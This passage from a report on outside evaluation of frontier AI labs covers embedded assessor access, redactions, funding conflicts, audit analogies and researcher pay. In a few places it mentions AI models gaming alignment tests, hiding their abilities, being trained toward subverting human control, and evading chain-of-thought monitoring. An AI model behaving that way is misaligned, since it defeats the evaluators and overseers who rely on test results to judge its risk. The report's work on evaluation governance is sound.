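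OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside experts, said the assessors have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with a pilot, but it doesn't explain why the pilot falls short of the promise. Altman had himself chosen employees' access as the standard, and OpenAI's employees can use Slack and talk to one another without a list. Anthropic faces similar commercial risks and still gave METR's team access much closer to an employee's.

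OpenAI's November assignments also fall short of its own September principles, which called for assessors to check whether teams had followed the conditions of a safety case. As thezvi objected, none of the four assignments includes this check, which is the most important omission from the first phase.

### Six people for a whole lab

Anthropic's programme has a different weakness. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of practice, whereas METR's team has to keep up with a lab's internal documents while designing its own tests. But John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, hoped the arrangement would become standard.

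METR's earlier investigation of Anthropic's research pace took two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. A team of six could do that much work in under five weeks, so it might complete about ten such investigations a year if it did nothing else. That would be enough to examine the main risks, but not to follow everything that happens at a company releasing several models a year.

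Evaluators don't have to read everything if they can choose what to sample. Even a modest random sample will usually reveal a problem that affects 5% of a lab's incident records, but only if the evaluators draw it from all the records. METR couldn't draw such a sample from its first set of Hugging Face transcripts, because OpenAI had selected them. Broad access to internal systems can therefore matter more than a few extra evaluators.

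OpenAI's narrower assignments may produce better answers to fewer questions, provided that Apollo can get the records it needs. If all six members of Apollo's team work full time, they will have about 100 person-weeks for four claims, or about 25 per claim. That is close to what METR spent on the whole question of Anthropic's research pace.

Some critics doubt METR's independence for reasons unrelated to access. Clubic reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, considers METR too close to Anthropic because both have ties to the AI safety movement. Shared beliefs could make evaluators too trusting of a lab's staff, or too ready to accept alarming findings. More evaluators with different backgrounds would reduce that risk, but for now Anthropic gives employee-like access only to METR.

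### Trade secrets and missing standards

The labs' fear of leaks is reasonable. An evaluator who learns how one company trains its models can't forget it before starting work at another. But editorial control does little about this, because redactions keep information only from readers, and the evaluator still knows it. A cooling-off period, which bars evaluators from working for a rival for some time afterwards, would address the danger more directly. It would also reduce the number of evaluators available in a field with so few qualified people.

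Redaction protects secrets, but even narrow redaction categories can keep readers from seeing the facts on which a conclusion depends. The clearest example is METR's November report on Anthropic, which is missing more than half of its most informative evidence. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs told Reuters that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk.

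The lack of standards makes this worse. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in September that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" was premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains that companies rarely make structured safety claims that somebody could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether powerful models might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to game the test.

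Apollo Research is more optimistic about checking specific claims and has built its method around them, borrowing from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. It describes its principles as a minimal starting point. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo will test this approach. The claim "training did not incentivize subversion" is specific enough to investigate, but researchers have no agreed measure of how strongly a training run encourages subversion, so two competent teams could read the same records and disagree.

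OpenAI's point about missing standards is a good argument for flexible pilots but a poor one for redactions. When experts have an agreed test, readers can accept a pass without seeing all the data. Without one, they need to see the evidence and reasoning, including any evidence that OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove, to judge whether a conclusion is right.

Apollo also warned that embedded evaluations may not achieve much if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. A right to publish can't guarantee that the findings will influence those decisions.

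### The wait for results

Neither embedded programme appears to have produced a public report by December 2026. METR's November findings on Anthropic came from an investigation that began in August, two months before Anthropic announced the embedded team. If Apollo and Transluce started on the day of OpenAI's announcement, Transluce would finish its first assessment at the end of December and Apollo in mid-March 2027.

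Apollo plans to publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and detection. Both will list the questions it couldn't assess. METR has said its report on Anthropic will describe the limits on its access. OpenAI's terms don't appear to have changed since November. However, the company has released data on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, over time. thezvi called this "an excellent sign".

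## Who pays the evaluator, and what payment does to findings

Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate its models from the inside and pays METR nothing for similar work. It has some influence over both evaluators, because it can stop paying Accenture and end METR's access. Evidence from older industries suggests that this kind of influence can change what auditors report.

### Where the money comes from

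METR is funded by donations. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC (2026). The two figures aren't quite comparable, because a commitment may cover several years. Still, the commitments far exceeded the $15 million that METR had told donors it could use in 2026, about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work (*Progress Report*, 2025).

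METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, but labs give it access to their models and free tokens, worth about $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation alone.

Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, raised $40 million in August. CNBC reports that it grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. Investors expect a return, so a company like this eventually needs paying customers, and AI developers are obvious candidates.

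UK AISI has an annual government budget of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, according to Brundage and colleagues, while its American counterpart has far less. Politicians can cut a government institute's budget, though labs can't.

Accenture gets money from Anthropic, the lab it evaluates, and also does other business with it. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Spread evenly, Anthropic's share would be $200 million a year, almost 15 times METR's contributions in 2024. But Tom's Guide describes the money as investment in AI safety, so evaluation may receive only part of it.

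The embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI use a mixture of these models:

| Lab | Evaluator | Who pays | Help in kind or other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | METR, from donations | Office space and computers from Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Accenture's Faculty | Anthropic | Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Unclear | Access to material for its review |
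| OpenAI | METR | METR, from donations | Access to checkpoints and training records |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Unclear | Tools and computing power from OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Unclear | Works on OpenAI's premises |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Unclear | Anthropic invested in it in 2025 |

Anthropic said it was paying Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent. It thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund.

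### How a report softens without a lie

A lab that chooses its own evaluator creates a conflict of interest, because the evaluator wants to be chosen again. The evaluator's report depends on many judgments that honest people could make differently, such as whether to call a risk low or moderate, spend another day on a strange result, or put a caveat in the summary rather than an appendix. If the evaluator makes most of these judgments in the lab's favour, the report will be too mild even if every sentence in it is true.

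Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the evaluator's worry to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?" Brundage and colleagues warn that bias towards a paying client can also be unconscious.

Reports can also become milder when evaluators don't change their judgments and the models are no safer, because labs decide which evaluators to keep. Suppose eight labs each hire an evaluator at random. Half of all evaluators would honestly call the risk low, and the other half would call it moderate. In the first year, about four labs get a "low" rating and keep their evaluators. The other four switch evaluators, and about two of them get a "low" rating in the second year. That brings the total to about six, and it rises to about seven in the third year as the remaining labs switch again.

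Labs don't always behave this way, since a report from a demanding evaluator is more convincing. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence on automated research in May and still received employee-like access in October. But METR accepted Anthropic's overall risk rating each time, and nobody yet knows how a lab would treat an evaluator that rejected its risk rating.

### When no money changes hands

An evaluator that takes no fee still needs the lab's permission to do most of its work. METR lists 22 evaluations and reviews on its website from March 2023 to September 2026, and it did 19 of them in partnership with the developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download.

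This dependence weakens an evaluator's position before it has found anything. SecureBio disclosed that it agreed to test GPT-6 Astra in five business days, reduced the scope of its work, and ended up with four. Under the standard it was following, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. An evaluator that refuses such a short testing period may get no access at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

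An evaluator that loses access could also lose donations. Donors probably support METR partly because it can examine models that other groups can't, so a dispute with a lab could make METR less useful to donors. METR's wish to keep companies cooperating has already affected some of its wording and redactions.

Even so, an unpaid evaluator can more easily stop working with a developer. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR could still pay its staff, test public models and explain what had happened. A firm that depended on Anthropic's fees would lose both its access and its income. Large donations reduce the pressure on an evaluator but don't remove it.

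### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best test of whether payment changes findings comes from Gujarat, India, where some industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment involving 473 plants, conducted with the state's environmental regulator.

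The researchers randomly divided the plants into two groups. One group continued to choose and pay its own auditors. For the other group, the researchers changed the rules:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate high enough to cover proper measurements.
- They sent independent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings, a procedure called back-checking.
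- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Many of the readings they reported were just below the limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

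The plants also cut their emissions by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the plants that had polluted most. More accurate reports had made it riskier for a plant to break the rules.

The experiment's main limitation is that random assignment, central payment and back-checks all began together, so it shows that the package worked but not how well central payment would have worked without the checks. It also dealt with a cruder problem, since the auditors were reporting false numbers, whereas an AI evaluator is more likely to choose a mild interpretation of real ones.

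### Who paid for bond ratings

Credit ratings are a closer comparison because they also involve expert judgment about future risk. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. They used to charge the investors who read the ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used the gap between those dates to study the effect of payment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's on average. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. This is good evidence that the higher ratings depended partly on who was paying, though it doesn't prove that they were wrong.

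The consequences became much more serious when the agencies rated securities built from home loans. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report. Fees were only part of the cause. The agencies had also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. But a bank that disliked one agency's likely rating could take its business to another, so every agency had a reason not to look too hard for such mistakes.

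### Limits of the comparison

The Gujarat audit firms that worked under both sets of rules reported different results when their incentives changed, so an AI lab can't solve the problem simply by choosing evaluators with a good reputation.

Back-checking is much harder to copy. In Gujarat, a second team could take a reading from the same chimney, but no instrument measures whether the risk from a model is low. Some narrower findings are easy to check, such as whether a jailbreak works or whether a lab counted its survey answers correctly. An independent body could recheck a random sample of these, but an evaluator could pass every check and still be too lenient in its overall conclusion.

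Inaccurate bond ratings show up when borrowers stop paying, but an AI evaluator could underestimate the risk of a catastrophe for years without anything happening to reveal the error. Suppose it puts the yearly chance at 1% when it is really 3%. A decade without a catastrophe would have a 90% chance of happening if the evaluator were right and a 74% chance at the true rate, so it would provide little evidence that the evaluator had been wrong.

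Random assignment also requires enough evaluators to choose from. NPR reports that only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work, and most of the small ones specialise. If only two groups can properly judge a biology test, each will expect to work with the same lab again soon, so each still has a reason to stay on good terms with the lab even if somebody else assigns and pays them.

Finally, the Gujarat plants had to accept an audit, and the regulator that received the results could punish them, whereas a lab can refuse an evaluator or end its access. Proposals for a central fund, such as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, would have someone other than the lab choose and pay the evaluator, but the lab would still control access unless it had a legal duty to cooperate.

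### Accenture and the evaluators' letter

Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on 18 September 2026. The same day, an association of evaluation groups published the evaluators' open letter. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the signatories set out three minimum rules on commercial ties:

- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
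- The evaluator should not have other significant commercial business with them.
- The evaluator should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

These rules allow a lab to pay for an evaluation as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. A fixed-fee contract can meet that condition even if the lab is unlikely to renew it after a harsh report. To address this, the signatories separately ask for funding that evaluators could count on after an unflattering finding.

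The rule on other business is the hardest one for Accenture to meet. Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group the previous December, with about 30,000 Accenture employees to be trained on Claude. Accenture helps companies adopt the same models that its Faculty business is now evaluating, so a finding that Claude was unsafe could hurt its sales. NPR noted that the two companies' press releases about the evaluation didn't address this conflict.

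Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Working with both labs gives Accenture less reason to favour one over the other. But it makes money when businesses adopt either lab's models, so it still has a reason to avoid findings that would put customers off AI in general.

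Anthropic's own test of independence is that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company or depend on it financially. A firm as large as Accenture could survive losing Anthropic's business, which gives it an advantage over a small firm with one or two clients, but size doesn't guarantee independence. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for it. These fees made up less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, yet it still approved accounts that hid Enron's losses. The people who ran the Enron account had much more to lose than the firm did.

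The practical argument for hiring large firms is that the specialist groups have too few people. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on safety evaluation at nonprofits and government institutes. They put Apollo Research's staff at about 15 to 20, so the six people in its OpenAI pilot would be about a third of its staff. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord took in four teams of six, that would require 144 evaluators in total.

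That would put great strain on the field, but it doesn't show that only large firms can do the work. Training 30,000 consultants to use Claude doesn't teach them to detect when a model is hiding its abilities. Accenture is relying on Faculty for that expertise, and if Faculty needs more specialists, it will have to recruit many of them from the same small pool. Accenture can provide money, security and administrative support more easily than experienced evaluators.

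The letter's supporters have interests too. They include staff from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, all of which work with the labs, and a ban on other commercial business would exclude some of their largest potential competitors. The rule is still reasonable, given the evidence from bond ratings and Gujarat. A less strict rule would let Accenture do technical work under another evaluator, which would choose the tests and write the conclusions.

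### Conflicts that a checklist can miss

The signatories cite a standard called AEF-1 as an example of the rules they want. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that it has large gaps. AEF-1 covers staff of the evaluator who also work for the lab or its direct competitors at the time of the evaluation, but not those who recently worked or consulted for the lab or are discussing a job there. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

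In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, for example, the answer to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment was "No", even though one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR disclosed the talks elsewhere in its report, but another evaluator could complete the same checklist without mentioning such talks.

Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still has its stake, it partly owns a company that works inside its main rival. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but wouldn't prevent the work. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and most of Goodfire's work is for OpenAI's own researchers. But a critical report on OpenAI would be easier to dismiss if a competitor owned part of the company that wrote it.

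Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the rules of two American heart associations. The associations count a link to a competing product as a relevant conflict, and an expert with such a link can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. An AI evaluator could similarly let staff with conflicts explain technical details while others decide the conclusions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

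### Donors with stakes in the labs

Donations can also create conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced links between AI companies, wealthy investors, charities and the members of the AI Evaluator Forum. He found that some billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities are part of the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety.

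METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to AFP. That rule doesn't cover outside investors, who can gain just as much from a lab's success. Critics including David Sacks have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The forum post *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues more broadly that evaluation groups aren't independent of AI companies and that their work shifts the burden of proof away from those companies. Bak-Coleman says that even under AEF-1, an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

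Bak-Coleman's map shows connections rather than influence. A donor may have given the stake to charity or never discuss the evaluator's work with its staff. He anticipates these objections and answers that independence also depends on whether the public can trust the arrangement. He applies METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust an assessment materially less.

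It isn't clear which way donors would push the findings. A donor who owns shares in Anthropic might prefer a reassuring report, while one who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe might prefer an alarming one. Some donors may own shares and also fear a catastrophe.

One way to look for donor influence is to check whether METR is easier on labs its donors have invested in. This can't yet be determined from its published work, because METR avoided comparing companies in its only joint assessment and has had very different access to Anthropic and OpenAI. A milder report on one of them could reflect what METR was able to see. A fair comparison would need the same questions and access at both labs, and a public list of METR's large donors and their holdings.

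## How the pay gap sorts researchers between labs and outside evaluators

Donations let METR pay its staff without taking money from the labs, and its salaries are now close to those the labs advertise. The labs also give their employees shares, which a nonprofit can't do. This difference, along with mission and working conditions, affects which researchers join labs and which become outside evaluators. It can also affect how evaluators behave if they hope to join a lab or still own shares in one.

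### Salaries

The fairest comparison is between people who do similar work. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a job page from around January 2026, lists a base salary of $315,000 to $340,000. The team's work includes assessing models before release and coordinating with third-party evaluators. A March posting for the same role, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026), lists $350,000 to $500,000. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Alignment Science* listed a wider range in 2024, from $280,000 to $600,000.

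OpenAI offered $295,000 to $445,000 in May for a safety researcher on its Preparedness team, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*. The job includes tracking how far AI is automating OpenAI's own research, which is also one of METR's main subjects.

METR offers $286,000 to $503,000 to the people who run its tests (*Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*). It offers some specialists more, up to about $579,000, in two other postings. One is *Platform Engineer, Application Security*, and the other is *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, an August posting for investigators who would work inside labs for up to several weeks at a time. Banks and ordinary technology companies also want people with these skills, so METR competes with them as well as with the labs.

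| Employer and role | Date | Advertised annual pay, without shares |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment research | By April 2024 | $280,000–$600,000 |
| Anthropic, alignment research | By January 2026 | $315,000–$340,000 |
| Anthropic, alignment research | March 2026 | $350,000–$500,000 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness research | May 2026 | $295,000–$445,000 |
| METR, research engineering | By May 2024 | $180,000–$420,000 |
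| METR, research | By April 2025 | $158,000–$276,000 |
| METR, research | March 2026 | $250,000–$450,000 |
| METR, cloud infrastructure | March 2026 | $285,548–$428,581 |
| METR, running evaluations | 2026 | $286,000–$503,000 |
| METR, incident investigation | August 2026 | $402,048–$578,583 |

METR's research salaries appear to have risen steeply between 2025 and 2026, though the postings may cover jobs of different seniority. METR said in its March posting that it was open to paying exceptional researchers well above the stated range. The 2026 figures are consistent with the claim on METR's *Careers* page that its base salaries are "competitive with top AI labs".

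Visa applications show the salaries companies intend to pay particular people, whereas job postings give only advertised ranges. In visa filings from early 2025, Business Insider found average base salaries of about $390,000 for 14 technical staff at Anthropic and about $290,000 for 29 at OpenAI. These averages cover all kinds of technical work, but they suggest the advertised ranges are realistic.

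Government institutes pay much less. In 2025, UK AISI advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, with the top salary worth a little under $200,000. The main US federal pay scale, the natural benchmark for CAISI, had a maximum of $195,200 that year. A researcher at either institute could therefore double their salary by moving to METR, without joining a lab.

### Shares

Anthropic gives its full-time employees equity on top of the salaries it advertises. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Some very large packages probably raise that average, and it includes all employees, so a typical safety researcher may receive far less. But even a fifth of it would be $300,000 a year, more than any difference between METR's salaries and the labs'. METR matches employees' retirement contributions up to 8% of salary,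 which is worth roughly $30,000 a year to someone earning $400,000.

Shares can also become more valuable after an employee receives them. If a lab grants a new researcher $700,000 in shares, spread evenly over four years, that adds $175,000 a year to the salary. If the company doubles in value soon afterwards, the same shares add $350,000 a year. Someone who leaves after the first year normally gives up the remaining three-quarters. A researcher already at a lab therefore loses more by moving to METR than a newcomer choosing between the two.

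### Staff numbers

TIME counted 20 employees at METR in March 2024, and Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* put the number at around 35 in the summer of 2026. A recruitment company's guide, *AI Talent Benefits & Compensation Guide 2026* (2026), puts OpenAI at 4,500 employees, with plans to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, and Anthropic at between 3,000 and 5,000 in May. These second-hand figures cover all staff, including salespeople and lawyers, so they are a poor guide to how many safety researchers the labs employ, but they show that the labs can hire many more people than METR can.

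METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could already raise the money it needed but was held back by a shortage of qualified people. She ideally wanted a team many times larger, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), which relays the interview. In its job posting for people to run evaluations, METR acknowledges that it doesn't yet test models with the scale, speed and reliability that a formal role in regulation would require.

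If METR pays as much salary as the labs and still can't hire enough people, salary can't be the whole problem. The shares that labs offer may explain part of the shortage, or there may be too few people who can do the work. METR also narrows its pool of candidates by preferring people who can work in its Berkeley office three to five days a week and by asking for long experience in some roles.

### A model of the choice

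Economists call lower pay in a more attractive job, or higher pay in a less attractive one, a compensating difference. A researcher who cares about independence may accept less money from an evaluator, and a simple model shows how much this could matter. The researcher chooses the outside job if

ln(outside pay) + *b* > ln(lab pay)

where *b* is the value the researcher puts on the independence and mission of the outside job. Because of the logarithms, the choice depends on the ratio between the two offers rather than the difference in dollars. Someone with a *b* of 0 takes whichever job pays more. Someone with a *b* of 0.2 would take the outside job for up to 18% less money. A negative *b* describes a researcher who would rather work at a lab even for the same pay.

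As an illustration, suppose a lab offers a package worth $600,000, the middle of Anthropic's March salary range plus the $175,000 in shares from the earlier example. An evaluator offers $250,000, near the top of METR's 2025 range. Since ln(600/250) is about 0.88, only a researcher with a *b* above 0.88 would accept the evaluator's offer and its 58% pay cut. If *b* is normally distributed with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, about 9% of researchers would accept.

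At $400,000, which is close to the middle of METR's 2026 range for running evaluations, the share rises to about 34%:

| Lab package | Outside pay | Pay cut | *b* needed | Share choosing the outside job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600,000 | $250,000 | 58% | 0.88 | 9% |
| $600,000 | $400,000 | 33% | 0.41 | 34% |
| $600,000 | $600,000 | None | 0 | 66% |
| $1,200,000 | $400,000 | 67% | 1.10 | 4% |

The last row shows that a rise in the value of lab equity can more than offset a raise at an evaluator. If the lab's package doubles in value, an evaluator that pays $400,000 attracts a smaller share of researchers than one that paid $250,000 did before the increase.

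The results also depend heavily on the assumed distribution of *b*, which nobody has measured for AI researchers. Lowering its mean from 0.2 to 0 reduces the share at $400,000 from 34% to 21%, and raising it to 0.4 increases the share to about 50%.

Higher pay also changes the kind of person who applies. At $250,000, the average researcher who takes the outside job has a *b* of about 1.1 and would accept a pay cut of two-thirds. At $400,000, the average *b* falls to about 0.74, which corresponds to a cut of just over half. The average falls because everyone who would have come for $250,000 still comes, and the higher salary adds others who are somewhat less committed.

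### When the gap grows with skill

In the model so far, every researcher gets the same two offers. But labs can pay their most sought-after researchers several times what they pay other researchers, while nonprofits and government institutes usually cap pay.

Imagine 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom are exceptional. The other 900 choose between $600,000 at a lab and $400,000 outside, as before, and about 306 of them take the outside job. The exceptional researchers choose between $2 million at a lab and $500,000 outside. They would need a *b* of at least 1.39 to take the outside job, and only about one of the 100 has that. The outside evaluators therefore get about 307 researchers, one of them exceptional, and the labs get about 693, including 99 exceptional ones. For the exceptional researchers to choose outside work as often as the others, their average *b* would have to be about 1.2 instead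 of 0.2.

But a lab pays its highest salaries for skills that make money, such as training models more efficiently. An evaluator may need someone who is good at designing experiments, noticing suspicious transcripts or writing clear reports. If these skills aren't closely linked to what a researcher can earn, evaluators lose less than the example suggests. The loss is probably greatest in work that requires the same expertise as building a model, such as checking a model's training for signs that it learned to deceive.

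### Do outside evaluators lose the ablest people?

The best evidence on sorting among AI researchers comes from universities. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago summarises a study that linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US employment records. The share who worked in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Researchers who moved permanently from a university to a company earned 63% more than similar researchers who changed jobs within academia.

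The gap was much wider at the top. In 2001 the best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about twice as much as the best-paid 1% in academia ($595,000 and $301,000 in 2015 dollars). By the end of the period they earned almost five times as much ($1.94 million and $392,000). These figures compare different people, so they don't measure what any one researcher gave up by staying in academia, but they support the assumption that the gap grows with skill.

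Young researchers moving to large, established companies accounted for most of the increase in departures. Those who left published 65% fewer papers a year and obtained more than six times as many patents. The public might lose out similarly when a lab hires an evaluator, because the evaluator's findings would become the lab's property.

Besides higher pay, companies offered researchers the data, hardware and computing power that modern AI research needs and most universities couldn't afford. Evaluators are at a similar disadvantage because they have to ask the labs for access to the most interesting AI models. In the model, this lowers *b*, and a higher salary is an expensive way to make up for it. Better access would make outside jobs more attractive at no cost to the evaluator.

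The university study makes it likely that outside evaluators lose some of the most able researchers to the labs, but it is weak evidence of how many. It mostly covers the period before the labs became rich, and evaluators, unlike universities, have a mission specific to AI risk.

### Do they gain the most committed?

Researchers in other fields give up money for freedom. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) studied biologists finishing postdocs who had several job offers. Among the offers each person received, those from employers that let their scientists publish paid about a quarter less. That corresponds to a *b* of about 0.29, not far from the average of 0.2 in the illustration.

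The discount disappeared when Stern compared offers made to different people, because the best scientists tended to receive both more money and more freedom. This is a good reason not to judge the commitment of METR's staff by comparing their average pay with a lab's, since they might have had better or worse lab offers than the lab's own researchers.

Scientists differ in how much they value freedom. In *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (2014), Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach asked more than 1,900 doctoral students how much extra pay they would need to take a job that didn't let them publish. The answers varied widely, which fits a model in which a minority with a high *b* fills the outside jobs.

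Labs also let safety researchers publish. Anthropic's alignment staff contribute to papers, blog posts and talks. Outside evaluators differ more narrowly, in being free to say publicly that a lab's models are dangerous or that its evidence is poor. Stern's biologists weren't choosing whether to have that freedom, so the pay discount he found is only a rough guide.

Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR, an outside evaluator, in August 2026 and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). He wrote that he had enjoyed his old job and that some friends and relatives found the decision strange. He moved because he thought the stakes were so high, and he planned to study how misalignment arises in training and whether current protections are good enough.

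Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at about the same time. He was concerned that a company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out (Rai, 2026, *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*). In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argued that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. He thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

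Neither man said what METR was paying him or how much he had given up. They joined after METR had started advertising much higher salaries, so they may not have needed an unusually high *b*. Both had recently worked at leading labs, which is evidence that evaluators can attract some people the labs want.

### Can safety staff do more good inside?

Some researchers care about AI risk as much as Benton does and still choose a lab. An evaluator can report that an AI model deceives people, but lab staff can change how they train it. They also see problems months before any outsider and can repeat an experiment without asking permission. In the model, these researchers have a negative *b*, and they would stay at the lab even if METR offered the same total pay.

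Two of the researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had come from outside evaluators. Korbak was at UK AISI and Balesni at Apollo Research when they led *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper about detecting misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning, and both joined OpenAI afterwards. Korbak became the company's main technical contact for METR, and he understood from his earlier work what outside evaluators needed. But his influence depended on OpenAI continuing to employ him.

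The comparison also depends on who would do the job otherwise. If a researcher turns down a lab and the lab hires someone 90% as good, the researcher would have added only a tenth of the job's value by accepting. If METR has no suitable second candidate, the post stays empty and all of the work's value is lost. Barnes' account of METR's hiring suggests this often happens. The argument is weaker for rare experts whom a lab can't replace either, and for jobs where a small improvement could affect a model with hundreds of millions of users.

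Public announcements don't reliably show how many researchers move in each direction. Someone who leaves a lab over safety has a reason to explain the decision publicly, and newspapers are interested, while a researcher who leaves an evaluator for a better-paid lab job usually only updates a profile page. A count based on news reports would therefore exaggerate how often researchers choose independence.

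All three interpretations probably describe some researchers. Aggregate evidence most strongly supports the view that evaluators lose the most able researchers to labs, while the evidence for commitment and for influence inside labs comes mainly from individual careers. Finding out which matters most would require a list of candidates who received offers from both a lab and an evaluator, with the terms of each offer and which one they chose.

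### Hoping for a job at the lab

The pay gap affects evaluators even if they never move to a lab. Suppose an evaluator earns $400,000 a year and could earn $200,000 a year more at a lab, or $800,000 more over four years. If a harsh report lowers the chance of getting that job from 20% to 10%, it costs the evaluator $80,000 in expected income, a fifth of a year's salary. But a harsh report could just as easily raise the chance, since a lab that wants people who can find faults might be more likely to hire an evaluator after an impressive and embarrassing discovery.

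Research on revolving doors, where people move between a watchdog and the organisations it watches, has found both effects. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied credit analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. Before they left, these analysts rated their future employers more favourably than other agencies did. They did not do this for the other companies they rated.

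Patent examiners behave similarly. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, especially in years when the firms were recruiting.

Elisabeth Kempf's *The Job Rating Game* (2020) found a more encouraging pattern among analysts who rated complex securities. Investment banks were more likely to hire accurate analysts. When analysts' chances of moving to a bank improved, they had more reason to show their skill, and their ratings became more accurate.

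Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission fit both descriptions. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal followed the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases. Overall, lawyers who later moved to private practice seemed to have enforced the rules more aggressively. But the researchers found some evidence of softer enforcement among some groups, including lawyers who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the commission.

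The results differ partly because of who does the hiring. An ambitious lawyer can impress many law firms by winning a difficult case, but an analyst who hopes to join one particular company has a reason to please it. AI evaluators are more like the analyst, because only a handful of companies build frontier models, and an evaluator who wants to work for one has probably tested its models or will soon.

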